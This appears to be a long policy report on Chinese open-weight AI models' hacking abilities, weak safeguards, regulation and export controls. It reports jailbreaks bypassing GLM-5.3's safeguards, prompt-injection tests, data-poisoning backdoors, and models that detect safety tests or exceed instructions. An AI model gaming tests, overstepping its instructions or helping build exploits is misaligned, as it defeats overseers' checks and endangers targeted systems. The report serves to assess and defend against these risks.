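One of CAISI's main tests is ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch for the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score counts milestones on the way from crashing the program to running the attacker's commands. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) added results for Moonshot's newest model. The table combines results from the two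 reports and includes CTF-Archive, a set of difficult capture-the-flag exercises.

| Model | Country | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | China | 21% | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 32% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 38% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | US | 41% | 71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | US | 57% | 66% |

The joint report puts GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench rather than 21%, so differences of a few points mean little, and what each model achieved matters more. Kimi K3 failed to run its own commands in any of the 41 tasks, so its 32% score came entirely from partial progress. The most capable models ran their own commands in 20 tasks on average.

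The two institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the best American models did so in six or seven. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results suggest that Kimi K3 can sometimes complete an attack on a small, badly defended network if someone first gets it inside.

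The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was so much better at general tasks than at hacking. If Moonshot trained the model mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge and programming, it would have learned less about exploits. But Moonshot may also simply have put less work into security tasks.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, is considerably stronger. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security research firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for any openly available model. Counting an attack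 as completed after a single success is generous, but it is a reasonable measure of danger because an attacker can usually try again.

In separate tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes these violations as cheating. They also matter for defenders, because a company that asks the model to examine one server could find that it has done more than it was told to do.

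Estimates of how far Chinese models lag in cyber tasks are fairly similar. UK AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The two estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the gap has widened again.

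### What the models refuse to do

In July 2025, CAICT tested the safeguards of 15 open-weight coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When CAICT used more advanced prompts to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. They resisted requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes 53.7% of the time.

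These figures are dated, but they matter because a Chinese state institute produced them. CAICT also works with the developers of the tested models, and its parent ministry promotes their industry, so it had little reason to exaggerate. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT also found that manipulative prompts caused a "200% surge" in one reasoning model's harmful output. This means the rate tripled, but the result is harder to use because CAICT didn't name the model.

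CAISI's newer test shows that a refusal rate depends heavily on how a tester asks. CAISI gave 30 openly malicious requests to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them. Publicly known jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a safeguard) often made its answers less detailed. But GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI had it develop exploits in ten longer tasks that didn't mention a crime. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop such work either. This is partly a dilemma for every developer, since a security engineer might give a model the same task for legitimate work. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, but less often than other Chinese models.

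*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards switched on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM, so its comparison needs independent confirmation. CAISI's results for the previous version of GLM support the paper's main point about exploit development but suggest stronger resistance to jailbreaks.

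CAISI's refusal tests also compared Chinese models without added filters to American models with them. CAISI ran the Chinese weights on its own computers, so it didn't test any filters Z.ai may use on its own website. Testing without those filters is still the right way to judge what a criminal could do, because they don't come with the weights. Users can also remove the safeguards built into the models, so CAISI treats its results as the minimum risk.

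Refusal tests are also less reliable when a model can detect them, because a model that behaves better during a test will look safer than it is. Neo Research found that Chinese models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could detect when they were being evaluated, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that this ability rose within months from almost zero to nearly the American level. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Exploit tests are less vulnerable to this problem, because a successful exploit still counts even if the model detected that the target was artificial.

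### Whether outsiders can hijack them

Remler's summary highlights one finding, that agents using DeepSeek models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents using American models. The figure comes from CAISI's September 2025 report, which was nine months old when Remler cited it, and applies to the models of one Chinese company.

GLM-5.2 did far better in July 2026. CAISI put it in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, and planted instructions for four malicious tasks. For each task, the testers first picked the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, but none succeeded. They then used an automated system that kept searching for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of these than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American models. CAISI used only one malicious task for this part, so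 the ranking is uncertain.

This result makes it hard to claim that Chinese models as a group are easy to hijack. To judge the risk, a buyer would have to know which model an agent uses and how recently it was tested. Even a model that resists planted emails can start to behave unsafely because of its own memory and tools. Liu and colleagues found that agents kept reusing unsafe tools and that safety reminders in their instructions gave only superficial protection.

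An outsider can also disable a model without taking control of it. Researchers at Peking University found that a short prompt about the distance between two paths in a mathematical tree could make DeepSeek-R1 reason endlessly. According to ChinAI, random garbled characters could do the same. Sending many such prompts could use up a service's computing power.

### Insecure code and political triggers

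In 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code more often when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects, even though the programming task was the same. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that 19% of the code was vulnerable when the request contained no such words, and 27.2% when it said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Most reports cited the relative increase of nearly half, but the difference is only about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred. The effects were often stronger in a smaller version of R1.

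The defence contractor Booz Allen made a stronger accusation in *What's in America's Code?* (2026), after testing four Chinese models and one American model in May 2026. It compared the models' code for an unnamed client with their code for a US federal agency. The vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 130% higher for the agency, MiniMax M2.5's was 20% higher, and DeepSeek V4-Pro's was 5% higher. Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and Claude Opus 4.6's was 18% lower.

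Booz Allen's results don't fit well with its conclusion that a model's country of origin affects the quality of its code. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, below Claude's, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. DeepSeek's 5% is also a very small effect. The test included only one American model, so the firm can't separate the influence of nationality from differences between individual developers.

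Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* describes 3,389 runs but says the firm scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities because of refusals. The comparison behind the 130% figure doesn't show hostility to the United States in particular. Judging that would require the same score for a Chinese government client, which was among the 27 descriptions the firm tested.

Outside experts disagreed about the study. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Fox News that real officials would be unlikely to mention the FBI in a prompt, and that such keywords could change the output by themselves. He considered the evidence too thin for claims about Chinese models in general. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, found the study credible but suspected that the difference was "probably not that large in practice". He also said the trigger could appear even if no official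 typed it, because a coding agent reads a project's existing files, and a licence notice at the top of one may name the government agency that owns the code.

Booz Allen's test of refusals has a better design. The firm wrote pairs of similar tasks for American agencies, such as a tool to detect Chinese state hackers and another to detect Russian ones. If a model helps only with the Russian version, the distinction is political. The firm wrote that the Chinese models refused the version about China "in all cases", but its chart shows average refusal rates between 8% and 80%. The pattern is still informative, because some refusals included reasons. DeepSeek's refusal to write a website for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement, cited China's ban on it.

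A planted backdoor could cause the same flaws, but nobody has shown that one exists. Booz Allen says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional. Heim finds it implausible that Chinese developers trained their models to sabotage American code, and attributes the flaws to a side effect of fine-tuning them to follow the Party's views. The triggers CrowdStrike found fit his explanation, since they concern subjects the Party considers sensitive rather than particular foreign targets. Whatever the cause, the remedy for companies is to test all AI-written code.

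### The Western case against using Chinese models

American critics argue that these weaknesses, together with censorship and dependence, make Chinese models a security risk to their users. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) makes this case in a joint report published in November. It finds that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy, and that their security properties can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may miss. The chairmen compare the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which was cheap and became common in American networks before Congress had to pay to remove it.

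The strongest objection is that a company can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so that no data goes to China and nobody there can alter the answers. Remler accepts this but replies that the downloaded model is still politically biased and vulnerable to prompt injection. He adds that code written for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor.

His reply is reasonable for code, which can spread far from the company that ordered it. The results for GLM-5.2 make it weaker for prompt injection. The comparison with Huawei is also imperfect, because telecom equipment needs updates from its manufacturer, while a downloaded model stays the same until its user replaces it. That protects users from new tampering, but they have to find and fix any existing flaw themselves.

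The Chinese journal 文化纵横 treated this argument with suspicion when it published a translation of Remler's assessment in September 2026. In the introduction, it called the assessment a product of confrontational thinking, warned that the text did not represent objective facts, and described its many "security threats" as a way to lobby for the suppression of China. Remler does recommend policies that limit China's overall capacity to develop AI, but the test scores he cites don't depend on his politics, and some of them came from Concordia AI in Beijing.

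Chinese companies could answer critics by publishing more of their own tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers and found safety results for only 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Results for nine models were available by the day of release. The companies may have tested many of the others privately. Published results also need outside checks. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 did worse on several tests that DeepSeek hadn't included in its own report.

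### Where Chinese and Western testers agree

Chinese and Western institutes have rarely published results for the same version of a model, but their findings on safeguards are similar. CAICT rated 11 of 15 coding models as medium or high risk, and a year later CAISI found that newer models still helped develop exploits. In early 2026, both sides found that Chinese models could do simple hacking tasks but struggled with long attacks. Western testers have reported most of the more alarming scores since the summer, probably mainly because they tested newer models.

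The two sides disagree about how much a model should reveal on political subjects. In a joint test with Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content security risk. CAISI had the opposite concern, and found that a version of the same model was the most heavily censored Chinese model it had tested. CAICT has observed that Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign tests focus more on malicious use and extreme risks.

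CAICT's 2026 programme could make direct comparisons easier. CAICT invited companies to register their products for tests in June and July, and it plans to issue certificates and publish the results afterwards. The tests cover products including coding models, AI smartphones and security agents. Companies that expect a bad result can choose not to register, so the certificates will be weak evidence about the market as a whole.

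### Why the safeguards are weak

Intent is the least convincing explanation. A developer that wanted to arm criminals would be unlikely to train its model to refuse openly malicious requests or make it so difficult to hijack, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2. More plausibly, Chinese developers know about the danger and accept it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control how people would use or modify GLM-5.3 after releasing the weights.

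Limited computing power explains part of the problem. Filters that check every request need chips, and Zhipu said in early 2026 that it was "pushing every chip to its limit" just to serve its customers. But this can't explain weak safeguards in the model weights. Developers build those safeguards in during training, and doing so generally takes far less computing power than making the model capable.

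Strict safeguards also cost developers business by turning away legitimate customers. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said it had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after the leading American models refused to help. Z.ai promotes GLM-5.3 as a tool for defenders and offers to scan open-source projects for flaws. A developer competing with better-known American companies has a reason to offer such customers a permissive model.

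The best-supported explanation is a difference in priorities. Chinese models in Booz Allen's test refused up to 80% of tasks that Beijing would dislike, while GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten exploit tasks. The models and tests differed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But they show that Chinese developers can train a model to refuse when they consider a subject important enough, and the official standard's instructions are much more detailed on politics than on hacking.

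## Legal duties and the release of model weights

Chinese law regulates AI mainly where a company offers it to the public. A developer that opens a chatbot to users in China has to assess it, register it and keep its answers within official limits. Publishing only a model's weights has carried far fewer duties, even if the model is good at hacking. In October 2026, the government proposed supervising such releases through new export controls.

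### Before a service opens

The interim measures of 2023 require generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, including most public chatbots, to undergo a security assessment and register. Many companies have to register twice. If a shopping assistant combines a chatbot with search and ranking algorithms, its developer files the algorithms with the CAC in Beijing and the chatbot with the CAC's provincial office, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *China Trends and Developments*. In the filings, the company discloses how it manages risk, protects data, moderates content and lets people oversee the system. The CAC tends to be more cautious about products that rely on foreign online services, because these fall outside Chinese jurisdiction. The grid company's forecasting system would need neither filing, since the public doesn't use it.

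The 2025 national standard, issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets numerical thresholds for training data and model answers. Under the standard, a developer samples each source of training data before collecting it and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The developer samples the data again after collection and then filters everything it keeps. The model passes if at least 90% of its sampled answers contain none of the 31 listed risks.

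The 5% limit offers little protection against deliberate poisoning. Souly and colleagues planted a working trigger with 250 documents, which would make up 0.025% of a source with a million pages. The sampling might not flag these documents, because the random tokens in them are neither illegal nor offensive. A developer that finds a backdoor in its regular inspections should remove it, for example by fine-tuning the model further or making it "unlearn" the behaviour.

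The 90% threshold applies to the model's output before any outside filter processes it, so it measures safeguards that stay with the weights when someone downloads them. However, political content comes first in the standard's list of risks. Under the standard, a service should also avoid excessive caution by refusing only obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to obtain illegal content. The translators at Georgetown University doubted that regulators could enforce the stricter requirements, given the fierce competition and rapid releases in the Chinese industry.

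### After launch

The CAC can take down a public service that skipped registration, and it is more likely to do so if the service is popular or produces illegal content. App stores have to check compliance before they list a service. Companion chatbots need a security assessment once they reach certain thresholds, such as one million registered users. Yin and colleagues report that the founder of a service called Alien Chat faces criminal prosecution over pornographic content that its AI generated.

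The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has an article on AI in which the state promises to support research, provide data and computing power, improve ethical guidelines and strengthen the monitoring of risks. The newsletter AI Safety in China concluded that the article creates no new obligations for developers and doesn't address specific dangers such as AI-assisted hacking. Other amendments have more practical force because they raised the maximum fine for the most serious security failures to 10 million yuan (about US$1.5 million).

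TC260's guide to AI emergencies, published in September 2025, describes how a company should respond to harmful content, data incidents such as leaks and poisoning, and attacks such as tampering with a model. The company grades the incident on four levels according to the importance of the service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. The guide gives large-scale misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the highest level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data as an example of the second-highest. The company then contains the damage, perhaps by suspending the service or retraining the model, notifies regulators and reviews what happened.

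The guide is only advice, but it helps companies meet binding deadlines. Under separate CAC rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious cybersecurity incident within one hour, and most other companies within four. The guide is less useful for the newest dangers. If a chatbot explains hacking techniques, the guide classes this as a content problem, together with illegal speech, and it doesn't mention loss of control.

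Victims can also sue, but an opinion from China's Supreme People's Court applies a fault-based rule to software-based generative AI, so they must prove the provider's fault as well as the harm. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, the official commentary adds that the more autonomous a system becomes, the higher the duty of care its developers and providers owe relative to users. The court takes a harsher approach to AI in physical machines such as robots.

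### The WeChat flaw under the 2021 rules

China's rules on software flaws took effect in September 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product has to check it immediately, repair it promptly and report it to the industry ministry's database within two days. The report describes the flaw's technical features, the possible harm and the versions affected. The ministry passes the report to CNCERT and to a notification centre under the Ministry of Public Security.

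Calif told Tencent about the WeChat flaw on 24 July 2026, so Tencent's deadline for reporting it was 26 July. Tencent published the versions of the app that stopped the attack on 21 August. If it met the deadline, officials knew about the flaw for 26 days before the fix came out.

AI has made it easier to turn a description of a flaw into an attack. Calif had its first working exploit six days after it reported the flaw, and the finished worm after 18. A government team that started on 26 July and worked at the same pace would have had the worm on 13 August, eight days before the fix. There is no sign that this happened, but the example shows why early notice is more valuable to an intelligence service now than it was in 2021.

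Because Calif is an American company, it could plan a conference talk about its discovery without Chinese government approval. A Chinese researcher who made the same discovery could have told Tencent, but would have needed official clearance to publish it before the flaw was fixed. The rules also forbid giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. This would make it hard for a Chinese developer to set up a programme like Project Glasswing with foreign banks or power companies as members.

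### Do spies see the flaws first?

Western critics fear that Chinese intelligence services use the reported flaws to attack foreign computers before anyone can fix the flaws. The most detailed evidence comes from a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, who found that CNCERT shared reports of flaws with partners including a regional office of the MSS and the security company Topsec, which has been linked to military hacking. In 2022, Microsoft wrote that a rise in zero-day attacks by Chinese groups probably reflected the first full year of the new rules.

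The Atlantic Council report is good evidence that people with an interest in hacking could see the reports of flaws, but it doesn't trace a particular flaw from the ministry's database to an attack. Microsoft's argument is weaker because it relies on timing, and the Chinese groups could have become more skilled or bought more flaws. In 2018 Recorded Future reported on another database, which the MSS itself oversees. Someone had changed the publication dates of more than 260 flaws in it after the company drew attention to suspicious delays. This suggests that the MSS had something to hide, but it happened three years before the current rules.

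The Chinese government denies hacking and presents the rules as a way to get flaws repaired in an orderly way. Chinese officials and state media also point out that the NSA collects software flaws. The agency kept one in Windows secret for years, and after its exploit for that flaw leaked in 2017, criminals used it in the WannaCry worm, which also hit Chinese universities and petrol stations. The criticism is fair, but the two systems differ. American agencies decide whether to disclose flaws they have found or bought, while Chinese companies have to hand over flaws in their own products before repairing them.

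The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is a closer comparison. Since September 2026 it has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours about flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Security experts objected that this would also give governments a dangerous collection of unrepaired flaws. But the European duty is narrower and would not have covered the WeChat flaw, because nobody was known to be exploiting it.

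The Chinese authorities may expect companies to report flaws even in products they didn't make. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in software around the world, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The industry ministry suspended its cooperation with the division for six months because Alibaba hadn't also told the ministry promptly. The two-day duty applies to a product's maker, so Alibaba arguably hadn't broken it, but other companies could see that the ministry wanted such reports anyway.

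AI greatly increases the number of flaws this expectation could cover. In tests with Chinese universities and security companies, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). More than 1,000 were of medium or high risk, and some were in Android, Windows and macOS. If the Log4j case led Zhipu's partners to report flaws promptly to the government, Chinese officials learned of many flaws in foreign software at about the same time as its makers.

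### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

The duties on public services don't extend to everyone who builds a model. In a *Science* article summarised by AI Safety in China, Chinese legal scholars and industry experts describe Chinese rules as favourable to innovation because they exempt scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. They nevertheless recommend "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because of possible extreme misuse. The contributors included the lead drafters of two proposed AI laws and staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek.

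One argument for releasing weights is that it lets outsiders scrutinise the model. TC260 criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit their safeguards, and the tests described in the previous section would have been much harder without downloadable weights. But Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that openness is a matter of degree. Developers who publish weights usually keep their training data private, so outsiders can measure how a model behaves but can't search the training data for poisoned documents.

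Open weights also reduce dependence on American suppliers, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can keep using it even if Washington changes its policy. The short ban on foreign access to Fable 5 strengthened this argument far beyond China. Lawfare, an American site on law and security, argues that the ban damaged users' trust even though the government reversed it. It notes that Palantir, a US defence contractor, was recommending open-weight models to customers who wanted to "control their fate".

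The third benefit is influence abroad. Just Security reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over a year, and that developers had built more than 200,000 other models from Alibaba's Qwen family. These downloads make Chinese designs familiar to developers around the world, though they don't prove that companies use the models in products. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that open release helps spread Chinese technical standards in developing countries and widens the market for Chinese AI chips.

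Developers also have commercial reasons to release model weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that a company short of chips struggles to serve many users while training its next model. If it publishes the weights, users supply the computing power themselves. Free models also attract investors and talented staff. These reasons may not last, since some Chinese developers have started keeping their best models closed to earn money from them.

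### What a developer can't take back

The case against release is strongest for models that can build exploits. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and Framework 3.0 lists the same weakness. If Zhipu discovers a new jailbreak, it can correct the model on its own website the same day, but a criminal who has already downloaded the weights can keep using the old version for years.

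The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. Anthropic found the group in Changsha because it could read the group's requests and trace its accounts. If the same people had run GLM-5.3 on rented computers, no AI company would have seen their instructions. The loss is serious because much of the public evidence about AI-assisted hacking comes from the companies that run the models.

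Defenders also gain from open weights, particularly if closed models refuse to help them or aren't available in their country. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 after a break-in. The ChinaTechNews commentary *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) cites this case to argue against an American ban on Chinese models, which would leave the rest of the world able to download them.

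Timing partly determines whether attackers or defenders gain more. Fasano and colleagues write that members of Project Glasswing used Mythos to find more than 10,000 flaws before attackers had a comparable model. When an open-weight model with similar ability is later released, it does less damage to software whose makers have used that time to fix flaws. Organisations that use software nobody in the programme checked, including many in China, benefit much less from the delay.

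### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Zhipu's handling of GLM-5.3 suggests that Chinese developers have begun to take this problem seriously. The company announced the model on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights, explaining that the model's ability to find flaws had grown more than planned. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a report on a German AI site, Zhipu said the model's skills had improved most in the later stages of exploitation, the more dangerous part of an attack. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that only trusted partners could use the model at first. Zhipu published the weights on 28 August after two more weeks of safety evaluation.

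A researcher at Concordia AI said that, to the best of their knowledge, no Chinese developer had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying an open release. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) also reports that Zhipu screens risky requests, monitors the model's work and has trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training stays with a downloaded copy, and users can try to undo it.

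Two weeks may be enough to test a model, but not to fix the flaws it finds. Tencent took four weeks to fix the WeChat flaw, and makers of industrial equipment usually need much longer. To give these manufacturers enough time, Zhipu would have had to withhold the weights for months, as Anthropic did with its closed model, and risk competitors overtaking it.

The GLM-5.3 licence adds little security. ifeng's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the licence requires a security review only for organisations that have more than US$10 billion in annual revenue and want to offer the model as a service to others. These companies are the least likely to use the model for crime. The need for powerful hardware is probably a greater obstacle for amateurs, since even a reduced version of the model requires at least 217 gigabytes, but organised criminals can rent the hardware.

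Fasano and colleagues note that in September CAISI, an American government body, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had assessed. They argue that the weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, but accept that defenders benefit too.

### Kimi's missing hacking lessons

Moonshot chose a different method for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced in October 2026. It removed hacking material from the training data and from the simulated tasks the model practised on, but kept general programming. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the company planned to publish the weights by 4 November and aimed not to release any that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

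Leaving hacking skills out of a model should work for longer than training it to refuse, because a user can't restore a missing skill just by removing a safeguard. But Anthropic attributed some of Mythos's hacking skills to general improvements, so a model that becomes very good at programming may gain some of the skills Moonshot left out. A skilled user could also fine-tune the model on public hacking exercises.

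The promise is modest because Moonshot could keep it while releasing a model nearly as capable as the closed American models that set the "absolute frontier". A model that knows less about exploits is also less useful to defenders for checking whether a flaw is serious. Moonshot accepted this drawback even though it argues that open models help organisations secure old software that gets little attention.

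### The export controls of October 2026

The government had been considering restrictions since at least the summer. According to a July Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026), the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, or even barring their public release. Nine days after the report, Xi Jinping praised openness at the World AI Conference but also said that AI must always remain under human control. According to ChinaTalk, these aims conflict because the benefits of openness, such as a better image abroad, are spread widely, while the harms fall on a security establishment that doesn't want strangers to have its hacking tools.

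On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they want to ban or restrict, including 23 in AI. The public could comment until 15 November, but a temporary rule took effect at once, according to MOFCOM's official announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). Until the final list comes into force, exporters have to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it to foreign users or let a foreign owner take control of it. They must tell the ministry who will receive the technology, where, for what purpose and at what price.

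A commerce ministry spokesperson justified the controls by warning that criminals or other non-state groups could use such technology against critical infrastructure, defence companies and government systems. The draft treats some kinds of export very differently from others.

| Technology or activity | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Export ban |
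| Core technology of models trained on key sensitive state data | Export ban |
| Agents serving critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Export ban |
| AI-assisted discovery of software flaws | Export restricted |
| Open-source release of AI technology | Automatic licence |
| Technology already public through open source or research papers | Not covered |
| Foreign use through a website, an app or a programming interface | Not covered |

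Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes the bans on models trained with sensitive data and on agents for state systems. The bans have a clear security purpose, because a foreign buyer might extract secrets from the model or learn how a Chinese control system works. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports an exemption for online access, which also makes sense, since a company that keeps the weights can still monitor users and cut them off.

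General-purpose models are harder to classify. GLM-5.3 can find flaws and write exploits, but its developer also sells it as a programming assistant. If officials count it as hacking technology, they could block the export of its successor. If they count only specialised tools, the bans won't affect the models that worry CAISI and Anthropic. In either case, the controls won't cover copies that are already public.

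CNAS saw the draft as a potential shift away from open weights, while Concordia AI subtitled its October newsletter "not the end of open weight", as the archive of AI Safety in China shows. The draft's text mostly supports Concordia AI's reading. The ministry's spokesperson said that automatic licences would let exports proceed almost as soon as a company files, and by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and foreign licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). But the government would still learn of a release in advance, and officials could later use the same system to slow approval or attach conditions for the most capable models.

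Jamestown expects rules that would allow free release of some models, require a review of others and restrict the most sensitive to domestic use. This would be a reasonable response to the risk if the review measured hacking ability. But the public registration system has so far concentrated on content, and ChinaTalk saw little sign in July that the government checked new models for dangerous cyber or biological skills.

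The controls also weaken TC260's complaint that other countries use export controls to block the AI supply chain. The commerce ministry now defends China's own controls by pointing out that all major economies have them. The ministry's argument about malicious code is similar to the US government's about Mythos. However, the Chinese draft leaves ordinary online access open, while the American order of June 2026 briefly closed it to foreigners.

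### Duties in Europe and the United States

The European Union imposes broader enforceable duties on developers. Under its AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties still apply if a developer publishes the weights, although it is then exempt from some paperwork. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

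The United States has no comparable federal law, although California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. The federal government has relied more on individual decisions, such as the order on Fable 5, and ChinaTalk describes the result as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" for frontier models. American policy on Chinese models mostly concerns who may use them. According to Lawfare, the defence bill of December 2025 required DeepSeek's models to be removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days. After Kimi K3 came out, officials suggested applying export controls to what American companies obtain from abroad, an idea that Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* calls "puzzling".

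A Chinese developer may have to give the European Commission an assessment of hacking risks that Chinese law doesn't clearly require. If it doesn't, the Commission can fine it and order it to withdraw the model from the European market, but can't delete copies people have already downloaded.

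## Military systems, escalation and talks between governments

None of these laws governs armed forces, and the EU's AI Act excludes military systems, but military AI has the same weaknesses as civilian AI. Chen Yixin wrote that better algorithms give one side the initiative in war. If so, an enemy who can cause those algorithms to make errors can regain the initiative.

### What Chinese writers fear in their own systems

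Chinese officers and defence academics discuss the problems of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, in specialist journals. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare, whose writers described shortcomings in data, sensors, communications networks, testing and protection against hacking. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it predates models such as Mythos.

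Sensors are the easiest part of a military system to deceive. An image-recognition system may mistake a painted decoy for a missile launcher, or miss a real launcher under a net whose pattern confuses it. Specially made glasses fool face-recognition systems by exploiting the same weakness, but a commander under fire has less time to check what the system reports.

The PLA is particularly short of combat data because China has not fought a major war since 1979. Its developers depend on exercises and simulations, so a model trained on them may fail against an enemy who behaves differently. An enemy could also use one set of radar signals in peacetime and save another for war.

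If a system can't explain why it recommends moving a brigade, the commander can only obey it blindly or ignore it, and ignoring it makes the system useless. Jamming or a strike on a relay station can also cut off the data. The system at headquarters may then keep giving confident advice based on an outdated picture of the battle.

Officers who want money for better sensors have a reason to call the existing ones poor, and the most sensitive assessments don't appear in open journals. The published articles are therefore better evidence of what Chinese experts worry about than of how well Chinese weapons work.

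Later Chinese texts pay more attention to who controls such systems. According to AI Safety in China, the government's November 2025 arms control white paper calls for human control of weapon systems and for mechanisms to check quality and respond to risks. In March 2026 Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, warned that attackers could plant backdoors in the AI models of nuclear command or other strike systems. Two months later Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), warned that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack.

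### How an intrusion could lead to escalation

Suppose two nuclear powers, A and B, are in a tense dispute over an island. Hackers from A break into B's command system, where AI combines radar, satellite and intelligence data and advises the generals. The hackers only want to read the data.

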